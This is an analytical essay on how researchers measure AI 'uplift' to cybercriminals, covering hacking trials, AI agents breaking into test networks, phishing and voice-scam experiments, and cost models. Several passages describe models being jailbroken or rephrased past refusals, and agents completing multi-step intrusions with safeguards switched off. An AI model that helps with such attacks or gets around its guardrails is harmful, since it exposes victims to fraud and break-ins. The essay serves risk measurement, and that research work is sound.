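- when the attacker got in, as well as when the victim noticed and reported it

- how the attacker got in, such as through a known flaw, a stolen password or a phishing email

- whether the logs contain traces of an AI attack framework

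- whether the attacker demanded or took money, and how much the victim lost

With these records, researchers could compare break-ins of the kind the new frameworks automate with crimes the frameworks barely affect. Suppose break-ins through known flaws doubled while fraud through fake invoices rose by 10%. Break-ins would have risen by 82% relative to invoice fraud (2.0 ÷ 1.1 = 1.82). If the average loss per break-in also fell by 40%, because attackers were now reaching smaller companies, total losses from these break-ins would have risen by only 20%. If the average loss per invoice fraud stayed the same, break-in losses would have risen by 9% relative to invoice fraud losses (1.2 ÷ 1.1 = 1.09).

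## Running controlled trials of hacking skill

Crime records can't show what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. Researchers can estimate this in a controlled trial by choosing at random who gets an AI tool. If the groups are large enough, skill and motivation even out between them, so a difference in results should come from the tool. The drawback is that volunteers attack practice networks with no money at stake.

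### Design choices

Eight choices shape what a trial measures:

- Participants: novices have the most to learn from AI, but may know too little to notice when it is wrong. A result for novices may not hold for skilled people.

- Comparison tools: the group without AI needs search engines and ordinary hacking software, because offenders have them.

- Tasks: if everyone can finish a task, or nobody can, the two groups will look the same whatever the AI contributes.

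- Time limit: someone who fails in eight hours might succeed in two weeks, so a short limit can make extra speed look like extra ability.

- Model: a chatbot gives advice that the participant has to carry out, while an agent runs the commands itself.

- Guardrails: with guardrails on, the trial measures what a public product adds. With them off, it comes closer to what the model could add for someone who gets around them.

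- Incentives: a volunteer on a fixed fee loses little by giving up, whereas an offender may expect a large ransom.

- Outcome: counting completed steps gives more information than counting completed attacks, but half an attack usually earns an offender nothing.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

RAND ran a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, which are complete attacks made up of linked steps (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The exercises used a capture-the-flag format, in which people prove that they have broken into a system by finding text hidden inside it.

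Half of the participants could use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used them as chatbots and had eight hours.

| Difference with AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Share completing the easiest chain | +18 percentage points | +5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who finished a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Most of the effects on completing a chain were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

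Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. Outside the trial, extra motivation may add little for an offender who expects a ransom and so already has a reason to persist. But early success could persuade someone who is only curious about hacking to continue.

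Guardrails also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. People with more practice at getting around refusals might have gained more from the same models.

The speed figures compare only people who finished, and AI can change who finishes. Suppose 20 of 100 novices complete a task without AI, in four hours on average. In a second group of 100 with AI, the 20 most skilled people finish in two hours, and another 18, who would have failed without AI, finish in seven. The average for AI users is 4.4 hours, so AI appears to slow people down even though it helped everyone who finished.

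The error can also make AI look more helpful than it is. If refusals led slower participants to give up, the remaining AI users would look fast even if AI had sped nobody up. A fairer measure is the share of each whole group that has finished after one hour, two hours and so on, because it also counts the people who failed.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Whether a result is significant depends on the number of participants as well as on the size of the effect. Let p₁ be the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about n people:

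n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The table assumes that 20% of novices succeed without AI.

| Success with AI | Gain | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 points | about 1,090 |
| 38% | 18 points | 96 |
| 49% | 29 points | 39 |

Detecting an 18-point gain therefore takes 192 novices. RAND's trial had about 78 people in each group, including both novices and technical participants. If half of them were novices, each group had about 39 novices. That is enough to reliably detect a gain of 29 points, but not one of 18.

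With 39 novices in each group, a trial would detect a true 18-point gain only 43% of the time. If the trial measured an 18-point gain, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a 2-point loss to a 38-point gain. A 38-point gain would nearly triple the success rate, from 20% to 58%. The result would not be statistically significant because the range includes zero, but the best single estimate would still be an 18-point gain.

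The relative increase from an 18-point gain also depends on the starting success rate. A rise from 20% to 38% nearly doubles the number of people who succeed, while a rise from 60% to 78% increases it by 30%.

The evidence that novices gain more than technical people is weaker still. Their gains differed by 13 points, but the margin of error on that difference would be about 28 points if both kinds of participant had similar success rates and group sizes. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take nearly 1,500 people. Aguirre and colleagues describe this evidence as limited, and it is too weak to support a claim that AI evens out skill among criminals.

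The results on the harder chains show that, even with the chatbots of 2025, most people could not complete a difficult attack in eight hours. This is useful evidence against a sudden increase in capable novices that year. But rare successes can matter when many people try. Even if none of 78 AI users had finished a chain, the true success rate could have been almost 4%. At that rate, 10,000 people trying would produce nearly 400 successful attacks.

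### Other trials with people

Meta ran an early trial in 2024 with its model Llama 3 405B and reported it in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The company recruited 62 internal volunteers, half of them experts in offensive security. They attempted one challenge using the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty using the internet and the model. Neither experts nor novices improved significantly. Everyone used AI in the second round, so gains from practice could have been mistaken for help from AI, and tiredness could have hidden such help. RAND's trial avoids this problem by using separate groups.

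Counting completed steps instead of completed attacks can reveal smaller effects. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues recorded 101 attempts by 38 novices at eight kinds of task. "Script kiddie" is slang for an unskilled attacker who runs other people's code. Participants with code from mid-2025 AI models got an average of 0.88 steps further than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

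A second analysis treated each task as one data point. It estimated a 59% chance that an assisted attempt would go further than an unassisted one, with an interval from 46% to 72%. Since 50% means no difference, this result also favored assistance but was not statistically significant. Assistance therefore probably helped on these tasks, but eight tasks are too few to be confident that it would help on others.

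Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. If the researchers identified weak performers by their scores without AI, some of this catching up would have happened anyway, because people who do badly once often do better on the next attempt.

#### A trial with an AI agent

The clearest positive result comes from penetration testing, in which people break into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) paired 40 people by similar experience and gave AI to one randomly chosen member of each pair. Everyone spent eight hours attacking an identical copy of a practice network.

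The AI users had Claude Code, a coding agent, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers chose this setup partly because it rarely refused requests during authorised testing. Two security experts rated each confirmed weakness from 1 to 8 points, and a third helped settle disagreements.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
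| Average number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People with findings inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who tested systems outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The share of people who got into the internal network rose from 15% without AI to 65% with it, and a trial needs only about 12 people per group to detect an effect that large. Even with 40 participants, the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 24 to 76 percentage points, so there is little doubt that AI helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. AI use cost only about $7.50 per participant.

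Several differences could explain why this gain was so much larger than RAND's. The model was newer, the agent carried out the work itself, refusals were rare, and participants got credit for partial progress and may have had more experience. The two studies are not enough to tell which of these differences mattered. A good next step would be a trial that gives some people a chatbot and others an agent running the same model.

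All participants attacked the same network, and 12 of the 13 AI users who got inside did so through the same application. Without that one weak point, the AI group might have done little better than the group without AI. The researchers would need to use more networks to solve this problem, because adding participants would not help. The group without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found, and one of its members had the highest individual score, 158.

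Yu and colleagues also let the same agent work alone. It found 22 weaknesses and scored 76, but never got into the internal network. They read this as a sign that deeper penetration still needs human involvement. One run is too little to establish that, because an agent with the same 65% chance of getting in as the people using it would fail about one run in three.

### A contest without random assignment

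Hacking contests attract far more participants than trials do, but the participants choose their own tools. In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, ran a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. According to its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision attempted at least one challenge.

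Of the AI teams, 87 solved at least one challenge (73%), compared with 441 of the human teams (46%). The company also gives two figures for how much more the AI teams solved:

- Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7.

- Among all teams, the company calculates a ratio for each challenge and averages the ratios, which gives 3.2.

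Averaging ratios gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solve. Suppose 5% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solve one challenge, and 60% and 50% solve another. The ratios are 5 and 1.2, which average 3.1, but AI teams solve only 27% more in total. Applying the 27% and 16% to the share of teams that solved anything gives a ratio of about 2.7 for the whole contest.

None of these ratios measures uplift, because nobody assigned the teams at random. Teams that enter a contest with a working AI agent have probably prepared more than the average human team. Some human teams may have joined out of curiosity and left after one attempt. A fair comparison would need each team's results from earlier contests, or a random draw to decide which teams could use AI.

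The AI teams' advantage shrank among better teams, from a ratio of 3.2 overall to 1.69 in the top 5%. The claim that elite AI teams work about four times as fast as elite human teams is based on only six AI teams, the top 5% of 120. Some narrowing is inevitable because the number of challenges is fixed. If the best human teams solve half of them, an AI team can solve at most twice as many. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

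Whether AI teams were faster than human teams depends on how speed is measured. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster overall, based on median times for each challenge. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average. Both can be true if a few slow teams raised the average. Both figures leave out teams that never solved the challenge.

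Contests are also hard to compare over time. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the median time to a solution, counted from the start of the event, fell from 26.1 hours in 2024 to 13.8 hours in 2026. But the number and mix of challenges also changed, and the company warns against reading the times as a fixed comparison of skill.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, 2026) found that agents working without human direction beat most human teams and came second overall in a different live contest. This is more reason to doubt that the single failed run in the penetration-testing study shows a general need for human help.

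### Results that age before publication

By the time RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026, AI agents could already do what nearly all of its participants had failed to do. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, in which they repeated the same challenges with Claude Code and two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and usage fees for the whole set came to less than $20. The researchers wrote simple prompts containing no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

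This follow-up had no novices and no comparison group, so it was not a trial. Security researchers set up the software, whereas a novice might struggle to install the agent or give up at the first error. Sperisen and colleagues expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help with installation. In at least one case, an agent built on progress that a different model had left behind on the target.

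Even so, the conclusion about access is convincing for these challenges. When people almost always fail and an agent almost always succeeds, a small sample is enough to show the difference. Researchers still need to learn how many novices can get such an agent running and would use it against a real company.

AISI's estimates show how quickly a trial can go out of date. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Task length is the time a human expert would need. At that rate, the length would have grown about fourfold between August 2025, when the newest models in RAND's trial were current, and the trial's publication. At AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, it would still have more than doubled.

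#### Agents tested alone

Tests without human participants are quicker to repeat. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. With the same computing budget, a model from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps, and one from February 2026 completed an average of 9.8. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

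AISI built harder networks in response. The hardest had stronger security than the 32-step network and no deliberately planted weaknesses. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off its cyber safeguards.

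Models still fail many challenges in other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra, the older of the two successful models, with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding new flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the "elite" category.

These tests measure what a model can do, not how much it helps a particular person. It saves time for a skilled attacker who could already break into the network, but it may let a novice do something they couldn't do before. The tests also provide little evidence about access to these capabilities. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*, updated in October 2026, reports that every leading US provider it tested now restricts its models from carrying out attacks on their own. A novice repeating RAND's prompts with one of these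 companies' current products might therefore get less help than the researchers did in April.

Offenders can run open models without a provider's restrictions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges, so an open model could probably solve many of them by that summer. AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months. A trial that takes four months to run and another four to publish may therefore come out after open models have caught up with the closed models it tested.

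Negative results go out of date faster than positive ones. If AI helped novices in January, newer models will probably help them at least as much in December, unless guardrails or defences improve, but a finding that AI did not help may hold only until the next release. Researchers could keep the challenges secret, run each new agent on them and recruit people only when the agents' results change sharply. RAND's follow-up cost less than $20 in usage fees, so frequent repeats are affordable.

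### From exercises to profitable crime

Practice networks rarely have anyone defending them. AISI's 32-step network lacked active defenders and common defensive tools, and no security team watched the models attack Zero Energy. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need defenders who can notice an attack and respond, although such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

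Defenders could reduce the uplift, because AI may make attackers easier to notice. In Yu and colleagues' trial, AI users made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted area, compared with eight by people working without AI. Four of the 20 AI users made most of the 505 attempts. Real offenders have no permitted area, but carelessly probing many systems can set off alarms.

A test without defenders can greatly overstate how much AI helps attackers. Suppose 15% of attackers would get into an unwatched network without AI and 65% with it, a ratio of 4.3. If defenders have a 5% chance of stopping an attacker at each action, and attackers take ten actions without AI and 20 with it, their chances of not being stopped are 60% and 36%. Overall success falls to 9% without AI and 23% with it. AI still helps a lot, but the ratio drops to 2.6.

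The exercises also end before an offender would make any money. If negotiation or laundering is the bottleneck, more break-ins may barely raise a gang's income, so a trial's success rate is only one input to an estimate of losses.

Volunteers differ from offenders in ways that could make a trial overstate or understate the effect of AI. Offenders risk prison and may stop when something looks suspicious. They can also spend weeks on one target, or drop it after ten minutes and try an easier one. Trials recruit people who have already agreed to attempt an attack, so they cannot measure how many newcomers AI would draw into crime.

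Offenders can also buy access and ready-made tools instead of working out an attack themselves. Che and colleagues compared AI with the internet alone, so their result doesn't measure uplift over those purchases. To measure marginal uplift, researchers could give the comparison group a budget and a simulated market selling access, stolen passwords and ready-made tools at realistic prices.

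## Running controlled trials of phishing and scams

In a phishing trial, researchers randomly assign targets, rather than AI users, to receive either a message written by AI or a different one. They count how many people in each group click a link, enter a password or follow a caller's instructions, which measures how persuasive the messages are. If they also record what each message cost to produce, they can estimate the cost per victim.

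### AI against spam and AI against an expert

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers recruited around universities. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to the recipient. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Email | People who clicked | Click rate |
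|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly edited | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Written by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Written by AI and checked by a person | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The AI messages got more than four times as many clicks as the spam, but no more than the experts' messages. The gain over spam is clear even in such a small trial, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 65 percentage points. The tie with the experts is much less certain, because the AI messages' true click rate could be up to 28 points higher or lower than the experts'.

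The experts also had a harder task, because they wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tool researched each person online and wrote to them individually. An expert who had done the same research might have beaten it. *Devicing and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports an earlier trial with 112 people, in which emails based on an expert method got 69–79% of recipients to click, compared with 30–44% for GPT-4. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) republishes the 2024 figures in a journal, so those figures may look newer than they are.

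A much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), tested the effects of personalisation and authorship separately on 7,741 employees of a German university. The researchers' software searched the web for each email address, and small open models turned the results into a profile and an email. For comparison, a senior security researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets.

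| Email | Clicks | Delivered | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human | 79 | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI | 65 | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised, AI | 330 | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, human | 24 | 99 | 24.2% |

The published rate for personalised AI emails is 10.0% because the researchers divided by the number of emails sent, whereas they used the number delivered for the other rows in the table.

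Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. But only people with information online could receive a personalised email, and most people who received a generic email had none. A fairer comparison group is 600 people who had information online but received a generic email.

| Information online | Personalised, AI | Generic, AI | Generic, human |
|---|---|---|---|
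| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

The six generic rates average 5.9%, so personalisation raised clicks about 1.8-fold (95% interval roughly 1.3 to 2.5). It barely raised clicks among people who had a lot of information online. The researchers found that the models paraphrased long profiles and lost the specific details.

The human expert still got more than twice as many clicks as the AI. With only 99 emails delivered, the expert's true click rate could be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's 10.4%. Larger models would probably narrow the gap, since ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small side test.

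#### The pretext can matter more than the author

In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and a communications professional write phishing messages from the same three pretexts, then sent the messages to 9,129 university employees.

| Pretext | Click rate, human | Click rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% |
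| Upcoming event | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All | 10.9% | 12.2% |

The overall gap is 1.2 points, with a margin of error of 1.3. The paper marks it as statistically significant, but the test statistic of 1.84 is below the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. GPT-4 clearly did better only with the event email. That comparison used one GPT-4 email and one human-written email, so it can't show that GPT-4 generally writes better event emails than people do.

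The choice of pretext made a much larger difference. Requests from a supervisor got more than four times as many clicks as job offers. All the emails appeared to come from inside the university, and the 34 victims who answered a questionnaire rated this as a strong reason for trusting the emails. A real offender would need a hijacked account to do the same, and a chatbot that writes well doesn't provide one.

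### Cost per victim

The cost per victim is the cost of a message divided by the share of messages that produce a victim. In this invented example, AI-written emails get three times as many clicks as generic emails and the same number as emails written by an expert. One click in 50 leads to a loss.

| | Generic email | AI email | Expert email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per email | $0.01 | $0.05 | $1.00 |
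| Click rate | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| Victims per 10,000 emails | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| Cost per victim | $12.50 | $20.83 | $416.67 |
| Victims for $500 | 40 | 24 | 1.2 |

An offender with a fixed list of 10,000 addresses gets three times as many victims by switching from generic email to AI. But an offender with $500 and an unlimited supply of addresses would get more victims with generic email, because it costs less per victim. AI gets no more victims from the list than the expert does, but it gets 20 times as many for the same money.

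The marginal uplift therefore depends on what the offender did before. An offender who used to pay an expert saves a lot of money by using AI. Most mass phishers never paid one, since spending $417 per victim makes sense only when the victim will lose more than that. AI could extend personalised phishing to victims with less to steal.

In the German trial, each AI email cost about $0.03, which came to $0.29 per click. The expert was far more persuasive but needed 29 minutes of work per click. Ignoring the cost of building the software, the expert would be cheaper than AI only at a wage below about 60 cents an hour.

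### A click rate with nothing to compare it to

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with the news agency Reuters to send 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, with a 95% interval of about 6.5% to 18%. The trial shows that AI can write phishing emails that fool some older people. No group received human-written emails, so the trial can't show whether AI-written ones fool more older people.

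A mock scam run without AI gives a rough benchmark. It impersonated a government agency and fooled 16.4% of 644 people with an average age of 85.6, according to Scimex's *How vulnerable are older people to online scams?*. That rate is higher than the 11% for AI, but the experiment also used letters and phone calls from a live agent, as Medical Xpress' *Scam awareness found to be best defense for older adults* (2023) describes, so the difference doesn't show that AI is less persuasive than people.

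The results for individual AI models are just as hard to compare. The 91 messages written by Meta's model got eight clicks, and the 33 written by OpenAI's GPT got none. With so few messages, GPT's true click rate could have been almost 9%, the same as Meta's. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reports that the test used only nine different emails, so a model's result may depend on one or two pretexts that happened to work.

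### Conversations and phone calls

Many of the largest losses come from scams that take weeks of conversation. Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do this work by having 22 volunteers exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

About 46% of volunteers (roughly ten people) installed the app when the AI asked, compared with 18% (roughly four) when the human asked. They also reported trusting the AI more (p = 0.007). The evidence on installations is weaker because the same people dealt with both partners, and significance depends on how many installed the app for both. The p-value is 0.03 if all four who installed it for the human also did so for the AI, and 0.18 if none of them did.

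The partners also recommended different apps, and one app may have been more appealing. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, so an experienced scammer might have done better. Volunteers sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, which suggests that it kept them more engaged. But they had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial can't show how many strangers would have replied.

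Unlike with email, AI may also cost more than human labor for scam conversations, since scam insiders told the researchers that trafficked workers were still cheaper. A scam company would then have to weigh AI's better persuasion against its higher cost per conversation.

#### Voice calls

For *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026), Heiding, Verdun and colleagues gave 4,100 US adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls. The study compared six commercial voice systems with human callers, according to SecureLogix's *The script matters more than the voice* (2026). The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that the best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not people thought it was an AI.

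The sample is large enough to detect fairly small differences, but participants responded to a recording of a call they were not part of. This design can't measure how well an AI handles unexpected questions, or whether people would act on a real call as they say they would in a survey.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested live AI calls on 240 people who played employees of an invented company. Many revealed confidential information, including some who had been warned. This is better evidence that AI can hold such a conversation, but the participants had nothing to lose by revealing an invented company's secrets. A stronger trial would randomly assign people to receive live calls from either AI or human callers, on their own phones and without knowing when the call will come.

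### Scoring answers without any targets

The UK's AI Security Institute tests how useful a model's answers would be to a fraudster, which is an earlier stage in the process. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) uses three scenarios developed with police and policy experts: romance scams, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft. Each has versions for a non-technical individual, a technical individual and an organised group.

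The tests divide each crime into six stages, from planning to scaling up, with two questions per stage. One version states the criminal purpose openly, and another presents the same requests as harmless. The questions are fixed in advance, so they don't change in response to the model's answers. The researchers ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models.

An AI grader, GPT-4.1, scores each answer from 1 to 6 on two scales:

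- Actionability: a refusal scores 1, generic information 2, a draft that needs more work 3, and ready-to-use material 4. The top two levels are for tools that carry out tasks with some or very little human direction.

- Information access: a refusal scores 1, the equivalent of basic search results 2, and information organised more efficiently than manual research 3. Higher scores require detailed guidance, hard-to-find information or predictions.

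The grader agreed with human experts about as well as they agreed with each other on information access, but somewhat less well on actionability.

| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | 5.6% | 7.5% |

The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* concludes that the models it tested provide limited practical help. That is a fair description of the average answer, but an offender who meets a refusal can rephrase the request or switch to a model without guardrails. Two such "uncensored" models gave ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of answers. Presenting requests as harmless also raised scores by about one point on each scale.

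These scores don't measure uplift. Nobody completed the same tasks with a search engine, so the comparison with web search relies on the experts' judgement, as Mai and colleagues acknowledge. A ready-to-use message might fool nobody, or work no better than one from a kit. The scores can also miss gains, because they don't record the time a scam worker saves by using AI to translate and polish hundreds of ordinary messages.

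To measure uplift, researchers could ask some people to prepare a mock scam with AI and others to prepare one with search engines and existing templates. They could then time the work and test the scams on volunteers.

### From a click to a loss

Most phishing trials measure only clicks. Bethany and colleagues also measured data entry and found that 44% of those who clicked entered data. The share varied from 52% for GPT-4's supervisor email to 19% for its job offer. GPT-4's job offer got slightly more clicks than the human-written one (73 against 68), but fewer people entered data after clicking it (14 against 18), so which email appears more effective can depend on the outcome measured.

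A stolen password may not lead to a loss, because a second login check or a bank can still stop the offender. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial had recently almost lost money in a real scam before his bank declined the transaction.

Heiding and colleagues' 2024 trial did not measure how many clicks lead to a payment, so they borrowed rates from legitimate marketing. They assumed that each successful phish earns $136 and that building the AI tool costs about $16,000. If 7.9% of clicks lead to a payment, an offender in a low-wage country breaks even after targeting 2,859 people. At 0.6%, the offender has to target 54,123. Their estimate that AI raises phishing profits by up to 50 times therefore depends heavily on which rate they assumed.

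### Filters, warnings and wary targets

Trials usually make sure the messages arrive. Bethany and colleagues bypassed the university's email filters, which normally let through about 5% of phishing attempts. Suppose 4% of people click on a generic email that reaches them and 10% click on an AI email. If filters let through 5% of the generic emails and half of the AI ones, the AI campaign gets 25 times as many clicks per email sent, compared with 2.5 times as many per email delivered. But if filters block both campaigns equally, for instance because they link to the same fake website, the ratio stays at 2.5.

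Czybik and colleagues also put their sending server on the filter's list of approved senders. When they tested the filter separately, it flagged one of 3,949 emails. Filters may block more emails in real campaigns, since they can learn to recognise reused sender names.

Click rates also depend on what participants expect. The German university warned its staff about phishing a week before the first emails went out, which probably reduced clicks. The warning may also have made AI look better by comparison, because the generic human email resembled ones from earlier training. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which may help explain why over half of them clicked on the AI emails, compared with about a tenth of the German staff.

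A trial also can't show how far click rates would fall once everyone receives such messages and grows wary. Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits in their model may not last once people and companies adapt.

### The ethics of deceiving participants

A realistic trial has to deceive people, because telling them which message is fake would spoil the result. Gressel and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, monitored the chats for signs of distress, and told participants the truth afterwards. They reported no harm, but one participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". The researchers also limited the trial to seven days to reduce emotional attachment, so it can't measure how AI would perform over the months that a real romance scam may last.

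The German staff did not give consent and could not opt out, because the emails were part of mandatory security training. Czybik and colleagues argue that the study added little risk, since staff would have received generic phishing tests anyway. But those tests would not have involved searching the web for information about each person. To limit harm, the researchers reviewed every email, removed four, and analysed clicks without identifying individuals.

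Some researchers ask participants to judge phishing emails instead of sending the emails to targets. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails looked, because testing such emails on their intended targets raised ethical concerns. This is safer, but people who are asked to judge an email probably read it more carefully than they would in their own inbox.

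Because researchers can't take participants' savings, they could give participants money at the start and let them keep whatever they don't lose to a mock scammer. Researchers would then be measuring small real losses instead of clicks, although people may guard $20 from a researcher less carefully than their own money.

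## Turning task results into estimates of money lost

A trial may show that AI cuts the time a task takes by 90%, or that it doubles the share of people who click a link. To convert either result into dollars lost, a researcher also needs to know how much of the offender's costs the task accounts for, how many more crimes offenders commit when their costs fall, how much extra money they can launder, and how banks and victims respond.

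### When one stage gets cheaper

Let s be a task's share of the total cost of a crime, and suppose AI makes the task k times cheaper. If the old total cost is 1, the new one is:

1 − s + s/k

If writing messages makes up 20% of a scam company's costs and AI makes it ten times cheaper, total costs fall to 1 − 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.82 of their original level, a drop of 18%. Even free messages would cut the total by only 20%. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

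A modest gain on one task barely changes a gang's total costs. If AI makes hacking work 1.4 times as fast, as it seemed to for technical participants in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, and that work makes up 20% of a gang's costs, total costs fall by about 6%.

The formula assumes that a gang can take the money it saves on one stage and spend it on the others. If a scam company can't find more people to close deals, for example, cheaper chatting raises its profit but not its number of victims.

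### From lower costs to more crime

One simple way to model how offenders respond to lower costs is:

output = (new cost ÷ old cost)^(−e)

Economists call e an elasticity. If e is 1, offenders spend the same total as before, so an 18% fall in cost lets them commit 22% more crime. If e is 0.5, crime rises by 10%, and if e is 2, it rises by 49%. Nobody seems to have measured e for any cybercrime, so researchers have to assume a value. e could be low if companies are short of workers or promising targets, and high if lower costs attract newcomers. In the phishing model of Herley and Florêncio, cheaper tools can reduce total takings, which would make e negative.

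Most risk models leave out how defenders respond to losses. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by the organisation SaferAI about the models of Murray and colleagues, argued that attacks could multiply once they became very profitable, and that defenders losing too much money would then improve their defences. SaferAI's researchers agreed that their models include neither effect.

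*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a model with similar simplifications. The model treats extra attacks as a fraction of the existing number, which could undercount them if AI agents attack on their own at machine speed. It also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, which makes its estimate of harm too high.

Cash-out capacity can limit how much losses rise, because gangs have little reason to steal money they can't launder. If launderers can handle only 10% more money, losses are unlikely to rise by much more than 10%, however many extra victims gangs find using chatbots.

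### A worked estimate for romance-baiting scams

Suppose romance-baiting scams would take $10 billion a year without AI, chatting with victims makes up 40% of the scam companies' costs, and AI cuts the cost of chatting to a third. The cost per victim then falls to 1 − 0.4 + 0.4/3 = 0.73 of what it was. If the number of victims rises in inverse proportion to that cost (an elasticity of 1), the companies would defraud 36% more people. But if banks and wary targets stop a tenth of the scams that would otherwise have succeeded, losses are 1.36 × 0.9 = 1.23 times as high as without AI, which is an extra $2.3 billion a year.

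All of these inputs are invented, and each could plausibly be quite different. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their middle values.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Extra losses, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting's share of costs | 20% | 40% | 60% | $0.4 billion to $5.0 billion |
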